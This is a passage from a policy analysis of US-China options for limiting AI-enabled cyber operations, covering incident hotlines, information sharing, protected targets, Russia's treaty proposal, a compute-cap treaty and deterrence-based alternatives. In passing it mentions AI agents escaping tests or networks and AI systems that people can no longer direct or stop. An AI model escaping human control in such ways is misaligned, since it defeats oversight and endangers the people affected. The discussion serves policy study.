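People who favour narrow cooperation disagree about how narrow it should be. MacCarthy and Schonander, in a Brookings commentary, ask for the least. They want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and share methods for assessing and reducing a short list of AI risks: help with cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cripple infrastructure. The governments would not trade concessions. MacCarthy and Schonander call this approach "parallel", a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Red lines might follow once the exchanges had built some trust.

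Paul Triolo, a technology industry analyst, wants the talks to produce a "crisis management mechanism". The governments would "define red lines" on AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, the theft of models and their use by third parties. MacCarthy and Schonander, who report his proposal, think it is more than the next phase can deliver.

They are probably right about the theft of models, where a red line would amount to a limit on espionage. But their design has a weakness that Triolo's does not, because scheduled expert meetings are of little use when an AI agent is loose in a hospital network at three in the morning. For urgent events, they suggest only that each side might "perhaps" commit to contacting the other. The two governments could set up a crisis mechanism before they agree on red lines, by settling whom to call and what to report.

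Xiao's design is similar. It would start with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, which could later grow into a fuller crisis system. A joint technical group would meet regularly to compare testing methods, incident reporting and release practices. Xiao also suggests that the two sides explore protecting certain categories of infrastructure and drawing up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities, which goes well beyond the Brookings proposal. Sun is more cautious about military talks and would deepen existing principles before attempting substantive ones.

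The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, puts more weight on regular contact. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before an emergency. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly and Beall treat loss of control as the shared concern, meaning an AI system that people can no longer direct or stop. That is a sensible place to begin, because neither government gains from losing control of its own system. It covers less than Triolo's list, though, since most AI-enabled attacks so far involve systems that do what a criminal wants.

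Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, use the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998 as a model for keeping such a habit going. Under that agreement, American and Chinese officers discuss dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. Godek and Elmgren conclude that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. But China suspended the maritime talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. Because a dialogue can last for decades and still be unavailable when tensions are highest, there is good reason not to make an incident channel depend on one.

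Others see the talks as a way to restrain AI itself, or fear that they will become one. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposes using the dialogue to consider slowing the most advanced work. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* supports crisis channels, which leaves room for the AI incident channel, but opposes any drift towards enforceable limits. It argues that such limits would let other countries catch up.

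The designs also differ on who should attend. MacCarthy and Schonander worry that China will send a senior politician and the United States a team of engineers, as happened in Geneva. They want each side to send both. Triolo would add intelligence officers and staff from AI laboratories. Singer also favours using companies' expertise, provided governments bear in mind what the companies stand to gain.

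So far the two governments have fallen short of even the modest designs. They have held one exchange, as part of a trade negotiation, and announced no regular schedule. Xiao had advised both sides to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. The leaders met anyway, so such measures do not always stop talks at the top. It is less certain whether lower-level officials can still work together under those conditions.

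### What rivals could exchange without helping each other compete

One objection is that talks about AI safety leak useful knowledge. A method for testing whether a model can hack also shows how to draw out that ability. A good set of test problems can serve as training material. Techniques that make a model reliably follow instructions also make it more useful to an army.

The objection has force against sharing everything, but a good deal of useful information carries little risk. The governments can share how they look for dangers without sharing what they find in a particular model. They could start with:

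- the basic facts of an accident: when it began, which networks the agent entered, what it did there and whether its operator has stopped it
- signs of criminal activity that defenders can search for, such as the addresses of servers that a gang uses
- repairs for flaws in widely used software, once they are ready to install
- an outline of testing before release, including which dangers developers test for and who can halt a release
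- procedures for containing an agent during a test, such as cutting off internet access and rehearsing a shutdown
- definitions of terms such as "incident" and "loss of control"

Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and Brookings have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since 2019, and the project has produced three reports on terminology. Officials could adopt some of those terms instead of drafting new ones.

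Each side should withhold model parameters, unrepaired flaws, working attack code, the test problems themselves and ways of getting past a model's safeguards. MacCarthy and Schonander would share some material closer to what should be withheld, including methods of "red teaming", in which testers attack a model to expose its weaknesses. Discussing the general procedure seems safe enough, provided neither side reveals attacks that succeed against current models.

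A warning that an agent has broken out of a well-designed test unavoidably reveals to a rival something about what the agent can do. But American companies and the British government already publish a great deal about what the latest models can do, and Chinese developers reveal much more whenever they release a model's parameters. A government that withholds the warning leaves its rival to discover the intruding agent alone and guess who sent it.

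In face-to-face meetings, the risk is that an engineer may say more than intended. Experts also worry that attending could hurt their careers. Xiao reports that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet. Xiao wants them to be able to take part without fearing trouble over later travel, and suggests meeting online or in third countries. Governments could also send staff from public testing bodies, who know how to examine a model but need not know how a company plans to build its next one.

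## The case for explicit limits on AI and cyber operations

A warning channel helps when an AI agent accidentally enters a foreign power grid, but it does not prohibit either government from sending one there deliberately. Supporters of explicit limits think rivals should also agree on what they will not do. Some would start by banning operations against a few especially dangerous targets. Others want a binding treaty on state conduct, or limits on AI itself that would prevent the most capable hacking systems from being built.

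### Targets that rivals could agree to spare

Proposals to put certain targets off limits rely on states' self-interest. If attacking a system would hurt the attacker about as much as the victim, a government gives up little by promising not to do it. Scholars have applied this reasoning mainly to nuclear command systems, financial data and the core of the internet.

In 2014 Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, proposed that the major powers agree to keep out of one another's nuclear command systems. These are the sensors, computers and communication links through which leaders learn of an attack and give orders to their nuclear forces. If Chinese officers found American code in the network that carries launch orders and feared that it could cut the link, they would have a reason to launch early. The intrusion could then cause the strike that Washington most wanted to prevent. In 2021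 American and Chinese scholars working with the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies also recommended restraint.

A country could keep a promise to let only humans decide on nuclear use and still hack its rival's nuclear command network. Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans alone should make that decision, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wants the same. On 24 November 2026 he told the Security Council that combining AI with nuclear command was "a recipe for catastrophe", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

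In 2017, Tim Maurer, Ariel Levite and George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment proposed that the G20 countries promise not to manipulate the data and algorithms of financial institutions, and to help stop such manipulation when another state asked. Quietly altering a bank's balances does more harm than the delay caused by taking it offline for a day, because people start to doubt every record the bank holds, and the doubt spreads to other banks that have lent to it. The Bush administration reportedly dropped a plan to hack Iraq's banks before the 2003 invasion because it feared damage elsewhere. The proposal is easier for governments to accept because it leaves them free to spy on banks.

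The core of the internet is the infrastructure that everyone online shares, such as the system that finds a website from its name, the routing of traffic between networks, and the main cables. Attackers also depend on it for their own operations. Dennis Broeders, a Dutch scholar, argued in 2015 that states should not interfere with it. Two years later the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, a group of former officials and experts whose secretariat Klimburg directed, turned the idea into a proposed norm against substantial, intentional damage. The norm became part of the 2018 Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace. The United States joined the Call in 2021, but Russia and China did not.

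The argument from shared harm is weaker for rivals that would suffer less of it. Sanctions have cut many Russian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging system for international payments, and a 2019 Russian law prepares the country to run its part of the internet separately. In 2016, hackers whom the United States links to North Korea stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank by sending false payment orders. A government with little money in the world's banks has less reason to protect their records. Supporters can reply that the argument still holds between the United States and China, whose economies remain closely tied, and that a pledge between them would be useful even if North Korea ignored it.

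Isolation offers no such escape from a nuclear war, so the case for protecting nuclear command systems is the strongest, but this promise is also the hardest to write. A ban on sabotage alone would still allow spying inside the networks, which the defender could mistake for sabotage. A ban on entry would require intelligence agencies to give up one of their most valuable targets. Some of the satellites and radars in these systems also serve conventional forces, so an enemy would be tempted to attack them in a conventional war. A ban on entry is still the better choice, because a misunderstanding could do more harm than any intelligence could justify. The two sides could begin with the links that carry nuclear orders and leave the dual-use satellites for later.

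### Russia's proposal for a binding treaty

A treaty could cover far more than a short list of targets. Russia has proposed one in its *Updated Concept of the Convention of the United Nations*, a nine-page outline of what a convention on information security might contain. Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria joined Russia in sending it to the Secretary-General in May 2023, but China did not (United Nations, *Letter dated 15 May 2023 from the Permanent Representatives*, 2023).

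Much of the outline would make the voluntary UN norms binding, including those on critical infrastructure, emergency response teams and the use of a state's territory. States would also promptly share information about attacks and consult each other on activities that worried them. The outline calls for a verification mechanism under the UN but leaves its design to the negotiators.

It does not mention AI, but its list of threats includes free tools for computer attacks and instructions for using them, which could describe an open-weight model that is good at hacking. The Chinese government might regret such a clause, since Chinese companies publish many of the leading open models.

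When the Global Mechanism debated international law on 22 July 2026, Russia's delegate called the voluntary rules "clearly insufficient", according to the United Nations transcript. He wanted states to make them legally binding and asked López to schedule talks on this in the thematic groups. He cited the UN cybercrime convention, which 78 countries had signed by then, as evidence of demand. Russia also wants a rule requiring states to provide evidence when they accuse another state of an attack.

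China told the same meeting that states should conclude a new legal instrument, and that Russia's text could be "a very good basis for discussion". China was supporting negotiations without endorsing every clause. It also urged "greater prudence" in applying the laws of war to cyberspace, and Cuba said that applying them automatically would be a step towards militarisation. Ireland strongly disagreed, saying that these laws exist to limit suffering and do not legitimise war. Western governments therefore have some reason to fear that treaty talks would reopen questions about existing law.

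South Korea and Israel said existing law was enough. Ireland thought new rules would be premature, and Ukraine opposed them, binding or not. Brazil was again open to both applying the existing rules and adding new ones. Kiribati objected on more practical grounds, saying that its three-person delegation had spent three years negotiating the cybercrime convention and that its networks were "not one day better defended" at the end of it.

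#### Content and sovereignty

Western objections to the Russian text concern its content as well as the need for a treaty. The outline gives each state the right to "manage its information and cultural space" under its own laws. Like the Russia-China agreement of 2015, it counts harmful information as a threat. States would have to abstain from "hostile propaganda" intended to interfere in one another's affairs. A UN treaty with these clauses would give every party the same grounds to complain about foreign news coverage.

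The outline recognises freedom of expression but allows restrictions to protect national security, public order and morals. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, permits similar restrictions only when they are necessary, a test the outline leaves out. The outline also counts the lack of "institutional mechanisms to ensure de-anonymization" as a threat. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Dangers of a New Russian Proposal for a UN Convention* describes this as an attempt to legitimise surveillance.

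The dispute over sovereignty also affects attribution. The outline would bar states from making "unsubstantiated accusations" about cyberattacks, particularly to justify sanctions, but it does not specify who would judge whether an accusation was substantiated. A victim might have to either expose its intelligence sources or let the attacker accuse it of breaking the rule. The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that attribution and sanctions are for each government to decide. More evidence would help, but without a neutral judge the rule would mostly benefit the accused.

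Supporters can answer that an outline is only a starting point for negotiation. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* notes that Russia wanted the cybercrime convention to cover extremism, subversion and discrediting the authorities, but got a treaty on hacking and fraud. Other governments could presumably remove the propaganda clauses in the same way.

But they might have to keep removing them. A UN meeting in January 2027 will consider negotiating a protocol to the cybercrime convention. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) describes this as another chance for Russia to push for information controls. In November, the Russian government proposed international liability for the criminal use of AI.

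In July, France said that the most fervent advocates of a new treaty were trampling on existing law. Cuba argues that rules need legal consequences. Yet the UN Charter's ban on the use of force was already binding when Russia invaded Ukraine. Making new rules legally binding would not by itself restrain a state willing to break even that ban.

The treaty also has little chance of adoption in the Global Mechanism, where any member can block it. Even the Russian International Affairs Council, a think tank the Russian government helped found, has called universal binding rules "an elusive task". It blames Western opposition, above all from the United States.

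### Limits on AI itself

The most ambitious proposals would limit AI development. A model's skill at hacking comes largely from its general skill at programming and reasoning, so a government that wants to stop models from getting better at hacking may have to stop general progress in AI.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, drafted a complete treaty for this purpose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They use "superintelligence" in the researchers' sense, not the White House's. They mainly fear that such a system would escape human control and cause human extinction. They also list large-scale cyberattacks as a danger of AI, but one that humanity could probably survive.

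Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Training that took more than 10^24 operations would be illegal. Training that took between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller training runs would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the ban would have covered it.

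Algorithms also improve, so later models trained within the cap would be more capable than earlier ones. The draft therefore restricts some research. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

#### A path in five stages

No government would sign this tomorrow, and Scher and colleagues say so. They sketch one way in which the two powers might get there, calling it a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation:

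1. The two leaders issue a joint declaration that rules out certain uses of AI. Their governments start to track chips and study ways of checking limits.
2. Senior AI and cybersecurity officials get secure channels to each other. Once a year, each government confidentially describes its most consequential AI systems and the data centres that run them, without handing over the models. It also gives notice of major training runs.
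3. The two governments negotiate the cap and the research restrictions, and test ways to verify how chips are used.
4. The full agreement takes effect, with other countries taking part.
5. The world uses the time gained to work out how to build superintelligence safely.

The United States and China have so far taken these steps out of order. Their planned AI incident channel resembles part of the second stage, but they have not made the joint declaration.

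#### No first use of AI-driven attacks

The declaration would include a "No First Use" policy for AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, including power grids, financial systems, healthcare networks and election systems. The phrase comes from nuclear strategy. China has promised since 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first, while the United States has never made that promise.

The two leaders could make such a pledge at a summit without slowing AI development. The pledge might also calm a crisis. If each side fears that the other's agents could black out its cities within minutes, each has a reason to strike first, and a credible pledge would weaken that reason.

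But the pledge's wording has several gaps. "AI-driven" is unclear when a person approves each step that a model suggests, and it excludes attacks that people carry out by hand, which the voluntary UN norm on critical infrastructure already covers. Because the pledge only rules out attacking first, a government that blamed its rival for a criminal gang's attack could consider itself free to retaliate. The pledge is also weaker than existing law on hospitals, because the laws of war protect them even after the other side has attacked one. And it doesn't stop either country from planting code in a power grid for later use.

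A better pledge would drop the term "AI-driven" and forbid all attacks on hospitals. It could also commit each government to treating the acts of its AI agents as its own. The pledge would then be a short list of protected targets that does not depend on the rest of the treaty.

#### What a cap would cost

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up useful AI and America's lead, hurt industry and financial markets, expose secrets during verification, and create some opportunities for authoritarian rule. They argue that racing to superintelligence is worse, and that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable.

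The reply is persuasive only to someone who agrees that the risk is that large. A cap on training seems hard to justify as a response to hacking alone. It would not remove from use the models that already break into networks, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have copied it. It could slow improvements in attackers' tools, but it would also slow improvements in the tools that defenders use to find and repair flaws.

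Another design would rely more on incentives than on prohibition. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international agency to check whether countries regulate advanced AI properly. Countries without its approval could not import the best chips. Belfield also proposes a joint AI project between the United States and its allies, and leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase of the plan. That order is easier politically, but it would delay any limits between the states most likely to attack each other.

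#### How states would leave

A government will be reluctant to accept a cap without knowing how it ends. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviewed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None included conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had done its job. They mainly set out how a single state can leave.

Finke separates conditions for loosening a limit from conditions for ending the agreement. Above all, a good condition should reflect whether the danger has fallen. It should also leave governments enough control over their own decisions, since a state that feels trapped is more likely to cheat. Ease of verification and success in earlier treaties matter less. These aims conflict. For example, an expiry date is easy to verify, but it arrives whether or not the danger has fallen, and companies could spend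 the final months preparing to race again.

Finke recommends a fixed period. At its start, the parties would create an organisation to decide what would make further development safe. A state could leave early in extraordinary circumstances by giving four months' notice. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so the parties would have time to respond.

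Scher and colleagues would require a state to give twelve months' notice before leaving. In that time it would have to give up or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. This would make leaving much less dangerous for other states, but a great power is unlikely to sign a treaty that strips it of its AI industry if it leaves. Finke's terms are easier to accept, but they would do less to stop a country that left in order to race.

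### The Secretary-General's call and the 2026 Paris Call

On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked UN members to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

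At the Security Council the next day, he also called for common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to verify their risks. He said governments should hold AI companies to account as they do the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology.

This is a request for shared standards, not for a ban on any cyber operation. A baseline could still reduce the danger if it required developers to show, before release, that criminals could not easily make a model hack without supervision. But a year is very little time. The UN took five years to agree on the text of a cybercrime convention after voting to negotiate one, and Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the idea.

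Two weeks earlier, on 9 November, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which is separate from the similarly named 2018 declaration. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

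The United States, China, Google and Meta stayed out despite the modest terms. The US government has preferred self-regulation, and in September Trump had a number of executives sign an agreement based mainly on it, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. A company that signed the Paris Call can still release a model with any level of hacking ability without breaking its commitments.

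## The case for relying on defence and deterrence instead

Norms, warning channels and treaties depend to some degree on rivals keeping their word. Sceptics doubt that they will, because hacking is very useful to states and hard to prove. They would rather states secure their own networks, punish attackers and stay ahead in AI.

A news report on 4 December 2026 strengthened their case. US officials told the New York Times that hackers linked to China had probably used an AI tool, Artex, to break into systems at several government agencies. Prokerala's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026) lists the Department of Agriculture, the FBI's national crime database and an unclassified intelligence system used by the CIA as targets. It is unclear how serious the breaches were. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the accusation as disinformation and called for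 new international rules on AI and cybersecurity.

Even if the officials are right, the breaches are weak evidence about whether China keeps its promises, because no agreement between the two countries forbids spying on government agencies. A sceptic would see the breaches as the behaviour of a government that expects rules to restrain only others.

### Why a promise might bind only one side

A stolen design can save a company years of research, and code hidden in a rival's power grid could be useful in a war. The hackers usually work from their own country, where the victim's police cannot reach them. A promise not to hack changes these incentives only if the victim can prove a breach and is willing to punish the offender.

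Jack Goldsmith's *Cybersecurity Treaties* (2011) points out that even Richard Clarke and Robert Knake, who wanted limits on cyberwar, did not propose a ban on spying. They thought the United States relied too heavily on spying to want a ban and that other countries might regularly break one. Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, saw three obstacles to a broader treaty: the powers lacked a common interest, the United States would struggle to offer enough to win concessions, and nobody could verify compliance.

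A harsher version of the argument is that a treaty would restrain only the United States. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American think tank, argues that Beijing wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. It says Americans would mostly obey a treaty because their courts would enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure nobody in China did. R Street cites the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Immediately after signing it, the Soviet Union secretly began building one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history, while the countries that complied restrained their own.

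This is a strong argument against a treaty that limits what each side can build, such as a cap on AI training. It is weaker against the political commitments that make up most of cyber diplomacy. US agencies are largely free to ignore those too, because no American court would enforce them. Some promises also require no change from the honest side. In 2015, for example, the United States promised not to conduct commercial cyber espionage, which it said it did not do anyway.

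### The early prediction that the 2015 agreement would fail

Within weeks of the agreement between Obama and Xi, some commentators predicted that it would fail. The National Interest's *Why the U.S.-China Cyber Spying Ban Will Inevitably Fail* argued that economic espionage was too central to Chinese strategy to stop. In a 1999 book, two Chinese colonels had treated economic harm as a form of warfare that a state could use in peacetime. China's science plan for 2006 to 2020 also encouraged "re-innovation" based on foreign technology, which many companies took as permission to steal.

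The article also doubted that Xi could speak for the party, the army and the provinces, which all had some say over hacking and might not all have agreed to stop. But it argued that Beijing could crack down when it wanted to, since a police campaign that summer had led to 15,000 arrests for alleged cybercrimes. Barely a day after the Rose Garden announcement, the security company CrowdStrike accused hackers tied to the Chinese government of trying to break into technology and pharmaceutical firms.

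"Inevitably" was too strong, though. If Beijing could stop hackers when it saw a reason to, outside pressure could supply the reason. The article mentions that before the summit, China had quietly arrested several people accused of stealing American commercial secrets. The evidence on theft after 2015 is disputed, but the prediction identified a real weakness in the deal, which relied on Beijing's continued interest in keeping it.

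### China as an equal

Nikita Shah, writing for CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that China now matches the United States in cyberspace and is ahead in some areas, including offensive operations. She compares the two countries on sophistication, scale, stealth and strategy. Chinese hackers have got into American energy, transport and water systems, the Treasury and the systems police use for wiretaps. Two years after the discovery of Salt Typhoon's intrusions into telephone networks, the US government still cannot say with confidence that the hackers are gone.

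Shah describes a Chinese supply of hundreds of thousands of trained people, backed by private companies that hunt for software flaws. China can therefore rebuild its hacking operations faster than the United States can disrupt them. She also reports suggestions that China built something like Claude Mythos a few years ago, but she offers this only as a possibility, and it is hard to reconcile with the common view that American models lead.

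Shah does not discuss agreements, but if she is right, Washington has less power to impose one. In 2015 a threat of sanctions led China to send a senior official to negotiate, and a more confident China might refuse. Parity could also make an agreement more likely, because a country that can no longer expect to win has more reason to accept limits. The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their nuclear missiles in 1972, after Moscow had roughly caught up.

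### "What they do, we do too"

On the flight home from Beijing on 15 May 2026, Trump said of Chinese cyberattacks that "what they do, we do too", which made it harder for Washington to appeal to shared rules. Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026) shows that he had first limited the comparison to spying, answering "I'm talking about spying" when a reporter asked whether he meant that or infrastructure.

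The reporter then asked about code China was hiding in American infrastructure. Trump said "you don't know that", conceded that it was "very possible", and added, without giving details, that "we're doing things to them".

The president's remark about spying conceded little, since rivals already tolerate it. His answer about infrastructure did more damage, because American officials have for years presented Volt Typhoon's intrusions as different in kind from ordinary espionage, and China can now answer that complaint by quoting him. Washington can still propose that both countries stay out of each other's power grids, but it will find it harder to present itself as the defender of a rule that only China breaks.

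Trump made the point more than once, so it was not a slip. In September he said of the Chinese that "they basically do what we do" (Human Events, *Trump confirms China spies on US after Iranian strike on Jordanian airbase*, 2026), and in November he boasted, "I think we spy better than they do" (*'We Spy Better Than China'*, 2026).

This frankness may be useful, because two leaders who admit to each other that their countries carry out cyberattacks and spying can at least discuss limits. Defense One's *Trump says he and Xi talked US, Chinese cyberattacks, spying* (2026) suggests, based on Trump's account, that Xi tacitly confirmed what lower Chinese officials always deny.

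### A lead in AI as the best defence

After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reported. In May he had also called the lead "of utmost importance" and the reason Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails at all, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026).

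Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that an effective agreement on AI safety is unattainable as long as China thinks it can catch up and does not fear reprisals for breaking the agreement.

Whoever has the best AI model could protect networks by using it to find flaws in widely used software and getting them repaired before a rival's model finds them. Anthropic followed this logic when it gave selected organisations early access to Mythos.

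But Lauryn Williams and Kuhu Badgi, also at CSIS, measure the American lead in months. A hospital that takes a year to install an update would not benefit from such a short lead. A lead also doesn't help against attackers who succeed with older tools and known flaws, as most still do.

### Persistent engagement and tacit bargaining

Other sceptics think that rivals can learn to respect limits, but not by negotiating them. In *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining* (2018), defence researcher Fischerkeller and political scientist Harknett point out that computer networks connect rivals all the time. Armies meet only now and then, so a government can hold its forces back and threaten to use them. A government that waits on a network will gradually lose secrets and influence, with no single loss large enough to justify a war. They therefore think that deterrence suits attacks comparable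 to armed force but not the daily competition below that level.

One alternative to cyber agreements is persistent engagement, a strategy that US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, adopted in 2018. Without waiting for an attack, its operators continually look for weaknesses in a rival's operations, disrupt those operations close to their source and make American systems harder to exploit. In the best-known case, around the 2018 US elections, Cyber Command reportedly disrupted the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that spread propaganda on social media.

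Fischerkeller and Harknett expect this contest to produce its own rules. They borrow the idea of tacit bargaining from Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy. Each side acts in a recognisable pattern, the other works out from it what limits that side is observing, and both adjust. Suppose that American operators always retaliate when they find Chinese code in a power grid, but only remove hackers who read diplomats' email. China could learn that the United States will not tolerate intrusions into the grid, and might stay out of it without ever promising to.

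In tacit bargaining, cooperation starts with conduct, and governments may later write down what they already do. Diplomats usually work in the opposite order, agreeing on a rule and then hoping that conduct will follow. Schelling thought rivals might need to acknowledge their distrust before they could reach a real understanding. Fischerkeller and Harknett think the 2015 agreement failed because explicit bargaining was the wrong process for this kind of competition, however skilful the diplomats.

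Fischerkeller and Harknett later called the result "agreed competition", adapting a term from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. *What Is Agreed Competition in Cyberspace?* (2019) sets the upper limit at any operation with effects comparable to an armed attack. They argue that states seem to have accepted that limit already, since cyber operations have rarely led to armed conflict. What is acceptable below it remains unsettled. The record fits their theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that few operations have yet done enough damage to be worth a war.

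In *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition and Deterrence in Cyberspace*, Miller and Pollard (2019) support the more active strategy but reject the idea that states have reached any agreement on how to compete in cyberspace. They think calling Chinese theft or Russian election interference "competition" makes hostile acts sound legitimate. They also object to treating cyberspace separately, because either side can respond to a cyber operation by other means, such as sanctions.

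### What the sceptics would do instead

Sceptics who agree on little else would start with defence. Shah wants Washington to reverse its cuts to its cyber agencies since 2025 and find ways to hold companies accountable for neglecting basic security. CISA, the main civilian agency, has lost many staff and gone nearly two years without a Senate-confirmed leader, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026).

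Shah disagrees with Miller and Pollard about punishment. She thinks cyber deterrence has failed to change China's behaviour, although she still wants a plan for responses outside cyberspace. Miller and Pollard would strengthen deterrence with sanctions and criminal charges. They value indictments even when the accused will never stand trial, because a public charge marks the conduct as unacceptable and helps rally allies.

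Public accusations can also backfire. If officials have to correct one, a rival can use the correction to cast doubt on the next, even if it is sound. In August 2026 the US Justice Department linked hacks to a Chinese firm whose clients, it said, included China's civilian intelligence agency and its military. CNA ran the story under the headline *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate* (2026). Officials then described the agencies as targets rather than victims, according to iTnews' *US officials backpedal on claims that gov agencies were hacked*.

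Keeping China behind in AI would require controlling both chips and models. The most advanced Nvidia chip China may buy under licence is the H200, which is not the company's best. The rules that the Commerce Department tightened in November also cover data centres abroad where Chinese customers rent computing power. But chip controls achieve less if China can copy the finished models. Three American developers have reported "distillation" attacks, in which a rival trains its own model on their models' answers.

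Stealing a model's parameters, or weights, would be a greater loss, because the thief would have the model itself. The leading laboratories are at or just below the third of five security levels on a scale devised by RAND, an American research organisation, according to a Financial Times report described in The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. If the report is right, Bessent's best defence could be stolen, though Anthropic replied that RAND had not had access to its systems.

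### Where defence and pressure fall short

Defences improve most slowly where systems are old. A water company may run its pumps with controllers that the manufacturer stopped supporting years ago, and it cannot easily shut them down for repairs. AI may find a flaw in such a controller in minutes, but someone still has to pay for a new one and install it. Many of the systems that Shah lists as penetrated belong to states and cities, which rarely have much money for this. Until their defences improve, even unreliable restraint by a rival has some value.

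Unspoken limits are also easy to misread. Fischerkeller and Harknett themselves warn that uncertainty about which operations are acceptable could cause unintended escalation, and that a state losing the competition might escalate on purpose. Miller and Pollard add that an attacker may underestimate how much its rival values a target. In the power grid example, Beijing might see American retaliation as preparation for war rather than a lesson about limits. AI agents make such misreadings more likely, since a rival may see a deliberate message in an action that no person ordered. Written rules can be vague too, but they at least give both sides the same text to argue about.

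Pressure and agreements can also work together, as the threat of sanctions and the trade-secrets pledge did in 2015. The legal article *Attribution by Indictment* cites a Washington Post report that China moved commercial hacking from its military to a civilian agency after the United States indicted Chinese military officers in 2014, so pressure alone may have changed who did the stealing. The 2015 pledge specified what Beijing had to stop doing to avoid sanctions.

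A sceptic could reply that the threat produced the result and the agreement's text added little. But governments find it hard to keep up a threat, and deterrence can lapse for the same political reasons as a dialogue. According to CSIS, the Trump administration paused its plans to sanction China over Salt Typhoon in December 2025 because officials feared that sanctions would endanger a trade deal.

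## Did earlier agreements change what states did?

Sceptics and supporters of agreements disagree partly about the facts. Rival states have made promises about hacking for more than a decade, so there is a record of what they did afterwards. It covers Chinese commercial hacking after the 2015 agreement, the use of hotlines, the US-Russia talks on ransomware in 2021, and attacks on critical infrastructure since UN members endorsed a norm against them. But nobody can observe what a government would have done without the promise, and most of the evidence comes from American officials and companies.

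### Chinese commercial hacking after September 2015

The best data on the agreement between Obama and Xi come from FireEye, an American security company that investigated break-ins for its customers. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) reviewed 72 groups that the company suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. It counted a case only if the hackers had got into a network from outside. Between early 2013 and the middle of 2016 it found 262 cases, 182 of them in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries.

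FireEye charted how many intrusions were under way each month but did not print the numbers. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives two of them and quotes FireEye's analysts. *A New Old Threat* (Segal and Laskai, 2018), a Council on Foreign Relations paper, gives the starting level. In *2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement* (2017), a thesis, US Navy officer Chua estimated the numbers for the months in between from FireEye's chart.

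| Month | Intrusions under way | Figure from |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | 60 | Segal and Laskai |
| April 2014 | More than 70 | FCW |
| December 2014 | About 35 | Chua |
| August 2015 | About 15 | Chua |
| September 2015 (agreement announced) | About 10 | Chua |
| May 2016 | Fewer than 5 | FCW |

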